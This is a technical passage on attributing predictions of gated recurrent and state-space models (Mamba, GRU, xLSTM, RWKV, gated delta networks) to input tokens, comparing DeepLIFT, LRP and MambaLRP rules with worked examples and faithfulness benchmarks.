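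The Rescale rule solves two problems with sigmoid gates. If the sum inside a gate is 6 and its reference value is 0, the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9975. The multiplier is 0.083, whereas the derivative at 6 is only 0.0025, so the tokens that hold the gate open still receive credit when it saturates. The multiplier also stays finite when the sum is close to zero, where it approaches the ordinary slope of 0.25 while LRP's ratio σ(s)/s becomes very large.

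The product of gate and signal needs its own rule. The 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues gives one and cites LSTM and GRU gates as a motivation for the method. The rule divides equally between the two factors only the part of the product's change that occurs because both factors changed. The 2017 paper presents rules for linear layers and functions of one input, and lists recurrent networks as an open question.

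Ancona and colleagues illustrate the effect of omitting a product rule with h = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). With x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and a reference of zero, h rises from 0 to 4. If the backward pass uses the Rescale rule at the ReLUs and ordinary derivatives at the product, each input scores 4, so the scores sum to 8 instead of 4. The 2016 product rule gives each input 2, since changing either factor alone would leave the product at zero. On their sentiment LSTM, DeepLIFT without a product rule diverged from Integrated Gradients, although the two methods agreed closely on networks without products.

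The DeepLIFT code in PyHealth, a library for health-care models, makes this error. It applies the Rescale rule to elementwise activations and uses ordinary gradients for all other operations. Ordinary gradients are correct for a linear layer but count a gated product twice. According to the *deep lift* documentation for Captum, a PyTorch attribution library, Captum's code can't access the sigmoids and tanhs inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM and GRU. Comparing the sum of the scores with f(x) − f(x⁰) reveals either problem.

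Poerner and colleagues got DeepLIFT to work on LSTMs by treating the gates as weights, with zero embeddings as the reference. This is signal-take-all applied to differences, so it again gives the gates no credit, and it can also miss part of the total. For a product y = ab with the gate a held at its actual value,

```
Δy = a Δb + b⁰ Δa
```

and the signal b receives only the first term. The second is zero if the signal is zero on the reference, as in an LSTM with zero embeddings, no biases and an empty initial state. With biases, the reference signal is usually not zero, and the scores no longer sum to Δf.

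### Sharing the change between gate and signal

MambaLIFT, the method of Kakati and Puhan for the vision model VMamba, treats no gate or selection parameter as a constant. For a product, it uses the same rule as the 2016 preprint:

```
R_a = b⁰ Δa + ½ Δa Δb        multiplier of a:  b⁰ + ½ Δb
R_b = a⁰ Δb + ½ Δa Δb        multiplier of b:  a⁰ + ½ Δa
```

Each factor gets the change it would have caused alone, plus half the interaction. Its multiplier is the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) similarly describes attribution methods in general as different ways of allocating independent effects and interactions.

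In the two-token example, the second token's gate multiplies the state left by the first. When both tokens change from a reference of zero to their actual values, the gate 1 − x₂ falls from 1 to 0.2 and the state rises from 0 to 1. The interaction is the product of these changes, −0.8 × 1 = −0.8, and is split equally, so each factor gets −0.4. The first token's score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The second token gets 0.8 for its own content and −0.4 for its effect on the gate, for a total of 0.4. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores.

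Holding the gate constant gave 0.2 and 0.8. Those scores measure how much of the final state's content came from each token, so the whole loss of 0.8 comes off the first token's score. The scores of 0.6 and 0.4 show how the two tokens together raised the output from 0 to 1, and they divide the loss between the token that was erased and the token that erased it. The first pair is better for tracing stored content, and the second is better for explaining why the output differs from its value on a particular reference.

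The two-factor rule also gives credit to a token that affects the output only by changing how much of the memory is kept. In the earlier example where MambaLRP missed such a token, the first token wrote 1.0 to the state, and the second wrote nothing but lowered the decay factor to 0.1. Suppose the reference has an empty state and a decay factor of 0.9. The first token then scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and the second scores −0.4, and these add up to the output of 0.1. MambaLRP gave them 0.1 and 0.

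The two-factor rule stops agreeing with Integrated Gradients when products are nested. If three tokens of 0.5 pass through the same recurrence, the output is 0.875 and doesn't depend on their order, so Integrated Gradients gives each token 0.292. Applying the two-factor rule step by step gives 0.281, 0.281 and 0.313. The last token gets more because the rule treats everything before it as a single factor.

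### The rules inside the scan

Let τ_t be the step size, since Δ now means a change. The backward pass through a VMamba block needs the following basic rules, where m is a multiplier:

```
linear layer   y = W x + b      m_x = Wᵀ m_y
activation     y = g(x)         m_x = m_y · Δy/Δx
product        y = a b          m_a = m_y (b⁰ + ½ Δb)
                                m_b = m_y (a⁰ + ½ Δa)
shared value   x used twice     m_x = sum of both multipliers
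```

If an activation's input has not changed, the program uses the derivative at the reference instead of dividing by zero. For convolutions, Kakati and Puhan apply the γ rule from MambaLRP to the changes.

What a token adds to the state, τ_t B_t u_t, has three factors: the step size, the input matrix and the content u_t. Each factor gets the change it would have caused alone, half of every interaction between it and one other factor, and a third of the interaction among all three:

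```
R_a = b⁰c⁰Δa + ½ c⁰ΔaΔb + ½ b⁰ΔaΔc + ⅓ ΔaΔbΔc
```

For example, suppose the step size rises from 0.5 to 1, B from 0 to 2 and the content from 0 to 3, so their product rises from 0 to 6. MambaLRP would assign all 6 to the content. Comparing with the reference gives 1 to the step size and 2.5 each to B and the content. These shares are the factors' Shapley values for this one product, meaning that each is the average effect of changing that factor over all six orders in which the three can be changed one at a time. Kakati and Puhan point out that the scores for the whole network are not Shapley values.

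The old state enters through another product, Ā_t h_{t−1}, so the multiplier that carries relevance from h_t to h_{t−1} is the average of the actual and reference decay factors. This avoids the rapid loss of early relevance that the half rule causes in an LSTM. The half rule is the special case in which both factors of the product have a reference value of zero. With an actual decay factor of 0.95, the half rule passes on 0.475 of the relevance at each step, and 0.06% remains after ten steps. If the reference decay factor is 0.9 instead, the multiplier is 0.925 and 46% remains, compared with 60% when the decay factor is treated as a constant.

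Relevance passes from Ā_t back to the step size through the exponential. The step size also affects how much new content enters, so the multipliers from the two paths are added before propagating further. The readout C_t h_t is an ordinary product of two factors. From the step size, B and C, relevance continues through their linear layers to the scan's input, so a token gets credit for controlling the memory.

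The normalisation layers subtract a vector's mean and multiply the result by a scale r, which is one over the standard deviation. Each normalised coordinate is the product of r and a centred coordinate, so the two-factor rule applies again. All coordinates share the same r, so the program adds up the multipliers for r from every coordinate and passes the sum back through the variance. MambaLRP instead holds r constant.

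Biases cancel because they are present in both runs. In the linear example from the first section, contributions of 2 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.5 gave an output of 2, and LRP left 0.5 with the bias. The output for a zero reference is 0.5, so the difference is 1.5, the sum of the two contributions. The bias still isn't attributed to anything, because it is part of the reference output, which the scores don't explain.

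### Checking the arithmetic

Kakati and Puhan checked conservation at 138 points inside VMamba-T and 194 inside the larger VMamba-B. The largest relative error was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error in double precision. The token scores matched the difference between the original model's outputs on the actual and reference inputs to about one part in ten million. MambaLRP's median gap of 31% on VMamba-T isn't directly comparable, because MambaLRP attributes the whole logit rather than the difference from a reference.

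They also deliberately introduced four faults, such as swapped scan directions and missing paths for the content. One fault, a wrong SiLU derivative for unchanged inputs, left conservation intact because an unchanged input contributes zero whatever its multiplier is. A second test caught this fault by checking whether the multipliers approach the ordinary gradient (with γ at zero) as the reference approaches the actual input. An implementation therefore needs both the conservation test and the gradient test.

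The method is slow, partly because it uses double precision. On VMamba-T, one reference took 2.17 seconds per image, about 39 times as long as MambaLRP. The main experiments averaged four references, which took 8.66 seconds when run one after another, or 3.17 seconds and 2.26 GB of memory when run as a batch.

### How much the choices change the scores

Many ways of dividing the interactions give the correct total. Kakati and Puhan changed one rule at a time in VMamba-T and compared the resulting maps with the originals on 1,000 images, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

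| Change | Rank correlation | Sum as a share of Δf |
|---|---|---|
| Injection: split two factors first, then the third | 0.995–0.997 | 1 |
| Injection: interactions go to the factor that changes last | 0.83–0.85 | 1 |
| Injection: no interactions | 0.15 | −0.007 |
| Old state: interaction goes to the state | 0.94 | 1 |
| Old state: interaction goes to the decay factor | 0.54 | 1 |

Without its interaction terms, the injection rule loses almost all of the total. The last two rows are relevant to whether a gate deserves credit. Giving all of the interaction to the state changes the map only moderately, while giving it all to the decay factor changes the map a lot. We can't use conservation to decide which assignment is right.

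The choice of reference matters even more. With a black, white or mean-colour image as the reference, the difference to explain is almost the same, between 8.93 and 8.98 logit units. But the map for the mean-colour reference has a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the map for black and 0.22 with the map for white. Averaging four random-noise references gave a rank correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for one. With this average, MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP in the main pixel-replacement test, though its advantage depended on how the pixels were replaced.

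The method keeps the paths separate, so it can also measure how much relevance passes through the memory, meaning that the scan reads it out at least one step after it entered. This share of the scan's relevance rose from 21% in the first block to between 59% and 76% in the third of the model's four stages. The total memory share of the logit difference depended strongly on the reference, and was 30% with noise, 10% with the mean colour and 56% with a blurred image.

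The ranking of blocks by the relevance of their selection parameters was less stable across references than the ranking by content, particularly in the early blocks.

### Shares are not effects

Selection had negative relevance in most blocks, which might suggest that the logit would rise without it. Kakati and Puhan tested this by resetting one mechanism in one block to its reference values and measuring how far the logit fell. The table gives the rank correlation between that drop and the mechanism's relevance for three kinds of reference.

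| Mechanism reset | Noise | Mean colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content entering the state | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Whole scan branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Skip term | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| τ, B and C together | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

Relevance has essentially no predictive value for selection and memory. With noise references, blocking the memory in every block at once raised the logit by 29% of the explained difference, although memory had a positive share of 30%. With the blurred reference, the logit fell by 15%, while memory's share was 56%.

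The product rule explains part of the mismatch. Resetting a in y = ab changes the output by b⁰Δa + ΔaΔb, but the relevance of a includes only half of the interaction term ΔaΔb. The two can have opposite signs. If b falls from 1 to −0.5, the relevance of a is 0.25 Δa, while resetting a has an effect of −0.5 Δa. Later blocks then respond nonlinearly to the reset. When the reference was so close to the input that interactions were negligible, relevance and effect agreed to within 0.14%. The mismatch therefore comes from large changes rather than from a programming error.

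MambaLIFT thus assigns the selection parameters a consistent share of the difference, but that share does not measure what they do. The fixed-coefficient test from the previous sections better shows whether a token matters through its effect on the step size.

### Choosing a reference for text

Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the reference by asking what we want to measure differences against. For images of handwritten digits, a black background is a natural choice. For DNA, they used the expected frequencies of the four bases, or averaged the scores over references made by shuffling the sequence. Text has no word that means "nothing here", so every explanation compares the input with some specific alternative.

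Zero embeddings are a simple but risky reference input for a Mamba language model. If the gate branch and the output projection have no biases, a zero input closes every gate, since SiLU(0) = 0, and every block outputs zero. Each normalisation layer then divides by a number close to zero. With a stabilising constant of 10⁻⁵, the reference scale is 1/√(10⁻⁵) ≈ 316. For a coordinate of 1 in a vector whose root mean square is 1, the two-factor rule would assign about 159 to the coordinate and −158 to the scale. These values sum to the correct 1, but in later blocks, where each vector mixes several tokens, they may end up on different tokens.

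Using real texts as the reference avoids this problem. Deep SHAP, an extension of DeepLIFT in the SHAP library, compares the input with many background examples and averages the results, so its scores sum to the output minus the average output on those examples. One SHAP example explains a text LSTM using the first 100 training sequences as the background, which takes about 200 runs per prediction. For a sentiment model, the scores show what makes a review different from a typical one. Shuffling the words of the same text gives a narrower comparison, because only the word order changes.

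A token that is the same in the input and the reference at the same position always scores zero, because its embedding hasn't changed. If the reference replaces only one word, that word gets the entire difference, and the method gives no more information than occlusion with a replacement word. The reference should therefore change every token whose contribution we want to measure. We can add references until the ranking of tokens stops changing, but even a stable ranking is relative to the set of references we chose.

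Researchers have also used reference-based attribution on language networks other than Mamba. Besides the LSTM work, *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) applied DeepLIFT to BERT, a transformer, to explain the model's choice of words for the start and end of an answer. This required a new backward pass for the inner products in attention.

Kakati and Puhan tested MambaLIFT only on image classifiers whose scan has one number per state and whose blocks have no gate at the end. They leave larger states and gated blocks to future work. The two-factor rule would also apply to the gate in a language model. If the reference were zero embeddings and the model had no biases, the rule would split credit equally between the gate and the scan's output, as MambaLRP's half rule does. If the reference were a real text, the split would depend on how much the gate and the scan's output each differ from their reference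 values.

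## Adapting the rules to other gated models

Many newer models combine a decaying memory, gates and normalisation differently from Mamba, and few of them have a published test of LRP. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to carry over to Mamba-2, RWKV and other gated models, but they tested only models built from the original Mamba block. There appears to be no published LRP test for xLSTM or RWKV. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers gated delta networks, but it works by comparison with a reference input. The GRU rules below have published tests, but the LRP rules for Mamba-2, xLSTM, RWKV and the gated delta rule are derived here and untested.

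### A recipe for a new architecture

1. List every product of two quantities that both depend on the input, including activations such as SiLU and divisions by a computed scale. Some are easy to miss. Griffin, a recurrent model from 2024, multiplies new content by an input gate and also by √(1 − a_t²), where a_t is the decay factor.
2. Decide which factor is the content. It is usually the one that the model adds to the state, while the other factor scales it or determines where it goes.
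3. Inside the recurrence, hold the other factor constant, because an equal split there would repeat at every time step. At a gate outside the recurrence, try both options.
4. Hold the scale of every normalisation layer constant.
5. Run Gradient×Input on the modified model. After each block on the way down, add the relevance of all positions to the bias shares collected so far. The first block where this total departs from the logit lacks a rule.
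6. Delete the highest-scoring tokens and compare the options from step 3. Several options may conserve relevance, so only a test of this kind can separate them.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) follows step 3 for a vision Mamba by treating the scan's coefficients as fixed, which makes the recurrence linear. Software can help with the first step. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) assign a propagation rule to each basic tensor operation instead of each layer. Their program had rules for 3,397 of the 3,421 operations in Mamba-130M, and the other 24 only split tensors. However, they did not test the resulting scores on Mamba, and a rule for every multiplication doesn't determine which factor is the content.

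### The GRU

A GRU has no separate cell state. With square brackets around the quantities that the backward pass holds constant, its equations are

```
z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)              update gate
r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)              reset gate
u_t = W x_t + U ([r_t] ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b
g_t = u_t ⊙ [tanh(u_t) / u_t]                     new content
h_t = [z_t] ⊙ h_{t-1} + [1 − z_t] ⊙ g_t           new state
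```

Poerner and colleagues used these rules with a small stabiliser added. The old state receives relevance directly through the update gate and also through the new content, where the reset gate scales the old state.

Suppose the old state is 0.8, the update gate is 0.25 and the reset gate is 0.5. The token contributes 0.6 to u_t, and the old state contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The new content is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and the new state is 0.2 + 0.57 = 0.77. The token receives 60% of the 0.57, or 0.34. The old state receives the remaining 0.23 plus the 0.2 carried over directly.

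The second route seems to matter in practice. In the test on newsgroup posts with marked words, LRP ranked a marked word highest in 85% of cases for the GRU, compared with 54% for cell decomposition, which follows only the direct route. For the LSTM, the two methods were almost level. Poerner and colleagues suggest that GRUs often reorganise their memory abruptly, which a method limited to the direct route would miss.

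When the gates are treated as constants, only the bias b and the output bias absorb relevance. A token that closes the reset gate, making the new content independent of the past, gets no credit for doing so. Splitting each product's relevance equally between its factors (the half rule) is a poor remedy, because it gives the update gate half of the relevance even when the old state and the new content are equal and the gate has no effect on the result.

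Poerner and colleagues also tested quasi-recurrent networks, whose gates depend on the last few tokens but not on the previous state. With the gates fixed, their recurrence is linear, like Mamba's scan. When the model predicted a verb's number correctly, LRP gave the subject the highest score in 90% of cases for the quasi-GRU and 91% for the quasi-LSTM, compared with 62% and 56% for Gradient×Input. This is some evidence that treating gates as constants also works for the newer linear recurrences.

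### Mamba-2

Mamba-2 simplifies the scan by using a single decay factor a_t for all the state coordinates of a head, which is a group of channels. Unrolling the recurrence, and leaving out the skip term, gives

```
y_t = Σ_{s ≤ t} (a_t ··· a_{s+1}) (C_t · B̄_s) x_s
```

This has the form of attention without a softmax. B̄_s acts as a key that determines where the memory stores the content x_s, and C_t acts as a query that determines what the model reads. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) likewise describes the output as a gated sum of linear-attention terms.

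Holding a, B̄ and C constant makes y_t linear in the content, as in the original Mamba. The new element is a normalisation layer inside the block, after the gate:

```
p_t   = 0.5 (y_t ⊙ g_t) + 0.5 [y_t ⊙ g_t]
out_t = W_o (w ⊙ p_t / [scale(p_t)])
```

Here w is a learned weight vector. If the implementation doesn't hold the scale constant, the relevance that reaches p_t sums to zero, as it does at Mamba's other normalisation layers. All the net relevance then passes through the residual connection, and the half rule can't correct this.

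With both repairs, only biases absorb relevance, and keys, queries and decay factors receive none. Suppose a text places Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and ends with the question "Where is Bob?" If "Bob" in the question affects the answer only through the query C_t, it receives zero relevance, and "kitchen" receives the relevance because its content is read from the state.

The closest published evidence comes from LaTIM's copying task, where Pitorro and Treviso measured an average precision of 0.70 for ALTI-Logit on Mamba-2, well above hidden attention. They had no MambaLRP result for comparison because MambaLRP covered only the original Mamba.

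### xLSTM and RWKV

The xLSTM architecture includes a layer called the mLSTM, which *Distil-xLSTM* (2025) describes as an LSTM with a matrix for its memory. Its main equations are

```
C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ                  memory
n_t = f_t n_{t-1} + i_t k_t                       normaliser
h_t = o_t ⊙ (C_t q_t) / max(|n_t · q_t|, 1)       output
```

The value v_t is the content, k_t and q_t are the key and query, and f, i and o are gates. The normaliser n_t contains no values, so if a program holds the gates, keys and queries constant, the denominator is constant and the output is linear in the values. The program should detach the gates, keys and queries before either of the first two lines uses them. Detaching them only in the memory update would let relevance leak back through n_t.

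RWKV also divides by a sum of weights. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write its central operation in the following form:

```
wkv_t = Σ_s e_{t,s} ⊙ v_s / Σ_s e_{t,s}

e_{t,s} = exp(k_s − (t − 1 − s) w)   for s < t
e_{t,t} = exp(k_t + u)
```

In this version, w and u are learned parameters that don't depend on the text, so no token can change the decay. A token with a large key can still suppress earlier content by increasing the denominator, but holding the keys constant hides this effect.

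For example, let two tokens have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 2 and −2. The output is (6 − 2)/4 = 1, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. Adding a third token with weight 4 and value 0 halves the output to 0.5 and the first two scores to 0.75 and −0.25. The scores still sum to the output, so relevance is conserved. But the third token scores zero, even though deleting it would double the output.

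Both models multiply the result by a sigmoid gate. Unlike Mamba's SiLU, a sigmoid can greatly inflate the relevance passing through it, so holding the gate constant is the safer first choice.

Wolf and colleagues instead write a whole layer, including its gate and convolution, as one input-dependent matrix and apply attention-based explanation methods to it for attribution. They describe the results for RWKV and other models as competitive with those of explanation methods for transformers.

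### The gated delta rule

Gated DeltaNet, the architecture that *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced, removes old content from a particular place in memory before writing there. Its state and readout are

```
S_t = α_t S_{t-1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ
o_t = S_t q_t
```

The decay α_t shrinks the whole memory. The write gate β_t controls how far the model replaces the content stored at key k_t, where k_t has length 1. With α, β, k and q constant, the readout has three terms:

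```
kept       α_t S_{t-1} q_t
erased    −α_t β_t (S_{t-1} k_t)(k_t · q_t)
written    β_t v_t (k_t · q_t)
```

All three terms are linear in either the old state or the new value, so relevance is conserved. The relevance of the kept and erased terms goes to the earlier tokens that contributed to the old state.

Erasure can make an earlier token's total negative. Suppose the first token writes 1 at key (1, 0), and the second writes 1 at key (0.8, 0.6) with α and β at 1. The query (0, 1) has no overlap with the first key. The second token's correction subtracts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the first token's content from the readout and adds 0.6 of its own. The scores are −0.48 and 0.6, and the output is 0.12. The negative score comes entirely from the later correction, so it doesn't mean that the first token's content opposed the prediction when the model wrote it.

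The token that causes an erasure gets no credit for it. Suppose the first token stores 5 at some key, and the second writes 7 at the same key with a write gate of 0.5. The memory then holds 6. We can divide this 6 in several ways.

| Treatment of the erasure | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and keys held constant | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Erased term charged to the second token | 5 | 1 |
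| DeltaTrace's rule | 3.75 | 2.25 |

The first row shows which token's content is in memory. The second row shows how much the second token changed the result, since the memory would have held 5 without it. The third row uses a reference in which both values are zero and the write gate is closed.

The signs are essential. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance at additions in proportion to absolute values. If a program did this when subtracting the old value from the new one, the first token would score 5.42 and the second 0.58, so erasing the first token's content would have raised its score.

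Results in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) suggest that the missing credit matters. In a variant with separate gates for erasing and writing, the delta correction improved accuracy on three tests of retrieving a planted fact by 7.6, 17.7 and 6.9 points. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that the decay, by contrast, is not selective. When we hold it constant, it reduces the contributions of all earlier tokens by the same factor.

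DeltaTrace assigns credit to the gates, keys and queries. Liang and colleagues run the network on the original text and on a reference in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each token being scored. For every product in the memory update, they weight the change in the first factor by the second factor's original value, and the change in the second factor by the first factor's reference value. They repeat the calculation with the two runs swapped and average the results. The scores sum to the difference in a fixed response's log-probability between the two runs.

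### Models that mix recurrence and attention

Recent language models such as Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H contain one softmax attention layer for every few recurrent layers. In an attention layer, each position compares its query with its own key and those of earlier positions, turns the results into weights P that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the values, O = PV. Since P and V both depend on the input, ordinary gradients count this product twice. Lee and Millan Arias tested a vision transformer on 1,000 images and measured a faithfulness score of −0.003 for Gradient×Input and 1.46 for LRP that sends relevance only through V.

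The simplest rule holds P constant and gives the values everything. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension of LRP to transformers, can instead give half to the weights. It then propagates that half through the softmax to the comparison scores x_i:

```
R(x_i) = x_i (R(p_i) − p_i Σ_j R(p_j))
```

This step doesn't conserve relevance. If the comparison scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Relevance of 1 at the first weight becomes 0.24 at the first comparison score and 0 at the second, so 76% disappears.

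Using different principles in attention and recurrent layers can therefore bias the scores. Suppose an attention layer copies token A and adds 1 to the logit, while a recurrent layer carries token B and also adds 1. If we treat the attention weights and the gates as constants, each token gets a score of 1. If we instead use AttnLRP's equal split in the attention layer and keep the gates constant in the recurrent layer, A gets only 0.5 for its content while B still gets 1. Ordinary gradients in the recurrent layer would inflate B's score further. We should either credit content alone in both layer types or credit control as well in both. If we credit control, a reference-based rule is better than an equal split, which would compound in the recurrence.

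Crediting only content still misses an important influence in hybrid models, because the recurrent layers help determine what attention reads. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that removing the earliest recurrent layer reduced retrieval accuracy to at most 0.05, even with every softmax layer intact. Transplanting that layer's state from another run redirected the retrieval. *The Key Handoff* (2026) examined four such models and found a similar dependence: attention gets the key from the recurrent layers, and a small number of its heads then look for the fact in the text that matches.

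Suppose a model is given a text in which a ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and is asked where the ball is. If the recurrent layers supply "Alice" as the query and attention retrieves "garden", treating the attention weights as constants assigns relevance to "garden" and none to "ball" through the query. The scores then understate how much the recurrent layers contributed to the answer.

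DeltaTrace follows both routes. Liang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, and compared it with FlashTrace, which traces the sources of a response recursively. The table shows how much of the known evidence appeared in each method's top-ranked text. For HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, the table gives the share of questions for which the method found every supporting fact.

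| Task | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the values of 2 keys | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Retrieve the values of 8 keys | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 81.9% | 94.2% |
| HotpotQA | 58.3% | 95.8% |

DeltaTrace also ranked tokens better on 9 of 13 tasks in a deletion test, but the test probably favours it because deleted tokens were replaced with the end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of crediting gates and queries, because FlashTrace differs from DeltaTrace in other ways too, and it tested no LRP method on the hybrid. On Qwen3-8B, a pure transformer, AttnLRP was slightly better than DeltaTrace on HotpotQA (87.5% against 85.4%) but worse at following variables (79.0% against 87.8% on average).

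We can apply the fixed-gate test to a single prediction from a hybrid model if we also record the keys, queries and attention weights. If replacing "ball" with another object changes the answer only when the model recomputes these quantities, a low LRP score for "ball" doesn't mean the model ignored it.

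## Measuring whether the scores are faithful

Most of the rules described so far conserve relevance, but they give high scores to different tokens. Real text has no known correct scores, so researchers usually measure faithfulness with a perturbation test on the model itself. They replace the highest-scoring tokens and check whether the output changes more than when they replace other tokens. The published comparisons of methods for Mamba rely on this test.

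### The perturbation test

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same test here as in the MambaLRP ablations. They ranked the tokens by their scores for the predicted class, then replaced them 10% at a time, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and recorded that class's logit each time. If the ranking is good, the logit falls quickly when the most relevant tokens are replaced first and slowly when the least relevant are. ΔA^F is the area between the two curves. Each text takes 20 runs of the model, because the curves share their first and last points.

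Suppose four tokens add 3, 1, 0 and −1 to a logit that would otherwise be zero, and a method ranks them in that order.

| Tokens replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Least relevant first | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3.125 |

ΔA^F is 3.25. A method that swaps the first two tokens gets 2.25, and one that reverses the whole order gets −3.25. Reversing a ranking swaps the two curves and changes the sign of ΔA^F, so the average over all orders is zero. A random ranking should therefore score close to zero, and a clearly negative score means a method tends to put the tokens in the wrong order.

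The measure uses only the order of the scores. It is in logit units, so a value of 4 for one model and 2 for another does not mean the method works twice as well on the first.

Some papers instead report insertion, which starts from a fully replaced input and restores the most relevant parts first. This produces the same inputs as least-relevant-first replacement, in the opposite order, so insertion minus most-relevant-first deletion is the same measure as ΔA^F. Trędowicz and colleagues use this form for video, with the probability of the target class in place of the logit. They evaluate both curves after restoring or replacing 1/16 to 14/16 of the input. Insertion therefore leaves 1/16 to 14/16 of the input visible, while deletion leaves 2/16 to 15/16 visible. This difference probably explains why random rankings score about −0.03 in their test rather than zero.

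A random ranking is the minimum control. Trędowicz and colleagues add a second one, which ranks patches by how close they are to the centre of the frame and ignores both the model and the video. This control scores 0.101 for ranking patches within frames on Something-Something v2, a dataset of hand actions, because the action tends to be in the middle. A similar control for text would rank tokens by position, with the last token first. Mamba models often depend heavily on recent tokens, so a method could beat a random ranking just by favouring the end of the text.

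### Choices that change the result

Deleting a token and zeroing its embedding are different interventions in a recurrent network. Deletion removes a step, so all later tokens move up by one position and the convolution mixes different neighbours. Zeroing keeps the step. In Mamba's first block, the biases and the neighbouring tokens then determine the step size, and the scan still decays the older state. If this decay keeps 95% of the state per step, zeroing 20 tokens in a row leaves 36% of what came before them, while deleting them leaves all of it. Part of a logit drop after zeroing can therefore come from the decay of information about older tokens that are still in the text.

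Trędowicz and colleagues tried both kinds of intervention on VideoMamba, replacing patches with the average of the video clip in one protocol and removing them from the scan in the other. Their method, READ, lowers the score of a patch whose contributions cancel, and the choice of intervention affected whether READ looked better with a weaker penalty. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, the weaker penalty improved the ranking of patches within frames by 2.7 standardised units when they replaced patches, but worsened it by 6.6 when they removed them.

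The measured effect of replacing a token also depends on which quantity is recorded. Suppose the predicted class has a logit of 6 and its only rival has 1. If replacing a token lowers the 6 to 2, the predicted class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.73, but the prediction stays the same, so accuracy misses the effect. The predicted class's logit does capture this change, but it can also fall when the probabilities stay the same, as happens if both logits fall by 4. The difference between the two logits avoids both problems.

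Testers must also choose whether to use the predicted class or the true one. An explanation should account for what the model did, which favours the predicted class. The choice probably matters little for the models that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned, because their accuracy was between 89% and 94%. It mattered much more for the sentiment LSTM in the word-deletion test, because it misclassified more than half of its sentences.

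Some teams sort tokens by the signed score and others by its absolute value. With absolute values, a token that counts strongly against the class is among the first removed, which raises the logit. In the four-token example, this lowers ΔA^F from 3.25 to 2.75 or 1.75, depending on which of the tokens worth 1 and −1 is removed first. Kakati and Puhan sort by absolute value, so getting the signs right doesn't improve a method's result in their test.

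### Results for Mamba language models and Vim-S

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared seven methods on Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), Medical BIOS (biographies of people in five medical occupations), SNLI (pairs of sentences that may agree or contradict each other) and Emotion (tweets expressing six emotions). They also tested the vision model Vim-S on ImageNet.

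The values in the table are ΔA^F. Two of the methods use the hidden attention of Ali and colleagues. Attention Rollout combines the attention maps of successive layers, and MambaAttr also weights them by gradients. "Basic LRP" is Gradient×Input with the normalisation scale held constant but without the three repairs specific to Mamba.

| Method | BIOS, 130M | BIOS, 1.4B | BIOS, 2.8B | SST-2, 2.8B | SNLI, 2.8B | Emotion, 2.8B | Vim-S |
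|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 | −0.014 | −0.037 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.200 | −0.634 | −1.434 | −0.043 | 0.083 | −1.533 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.661 | −2.300 | −1.908 | −0.675 | −0.747 | −4.228 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.296 | 1.065 | 1.937 | 0.322 | 0.331 | 4.314 | 1.217 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.228 | 1.076 | 2.241 | 0.452 | 0.292 | 0.530 | 2.427 |
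| MambaAttr | 3.126 | 3.006 | 5.326 | 0.341 | 0.343 | 3.849 | 2.676 |
| Basic LRP | 2.217 | 3.456 | 5.305 | 0.820 | 0.731 | 5.094 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 4.234 | 7.083 | 1.157 | 0.899 | 5.637 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. Across the eight combinations with the two larger language models, SmoothGrad always scores below random, and Gradient×Input scores below random in six. Gradient×Input and the random ranking have the same published score of −0.106 in a seventh, SST-2 at 1.4 billion parameters, which may be a copying error. Integrated Gradients scores above zero everywhere but usually far below MambaLRP. It comes closest to MambaLRP on the largest Emotion model, where it also beats MambaAttr.

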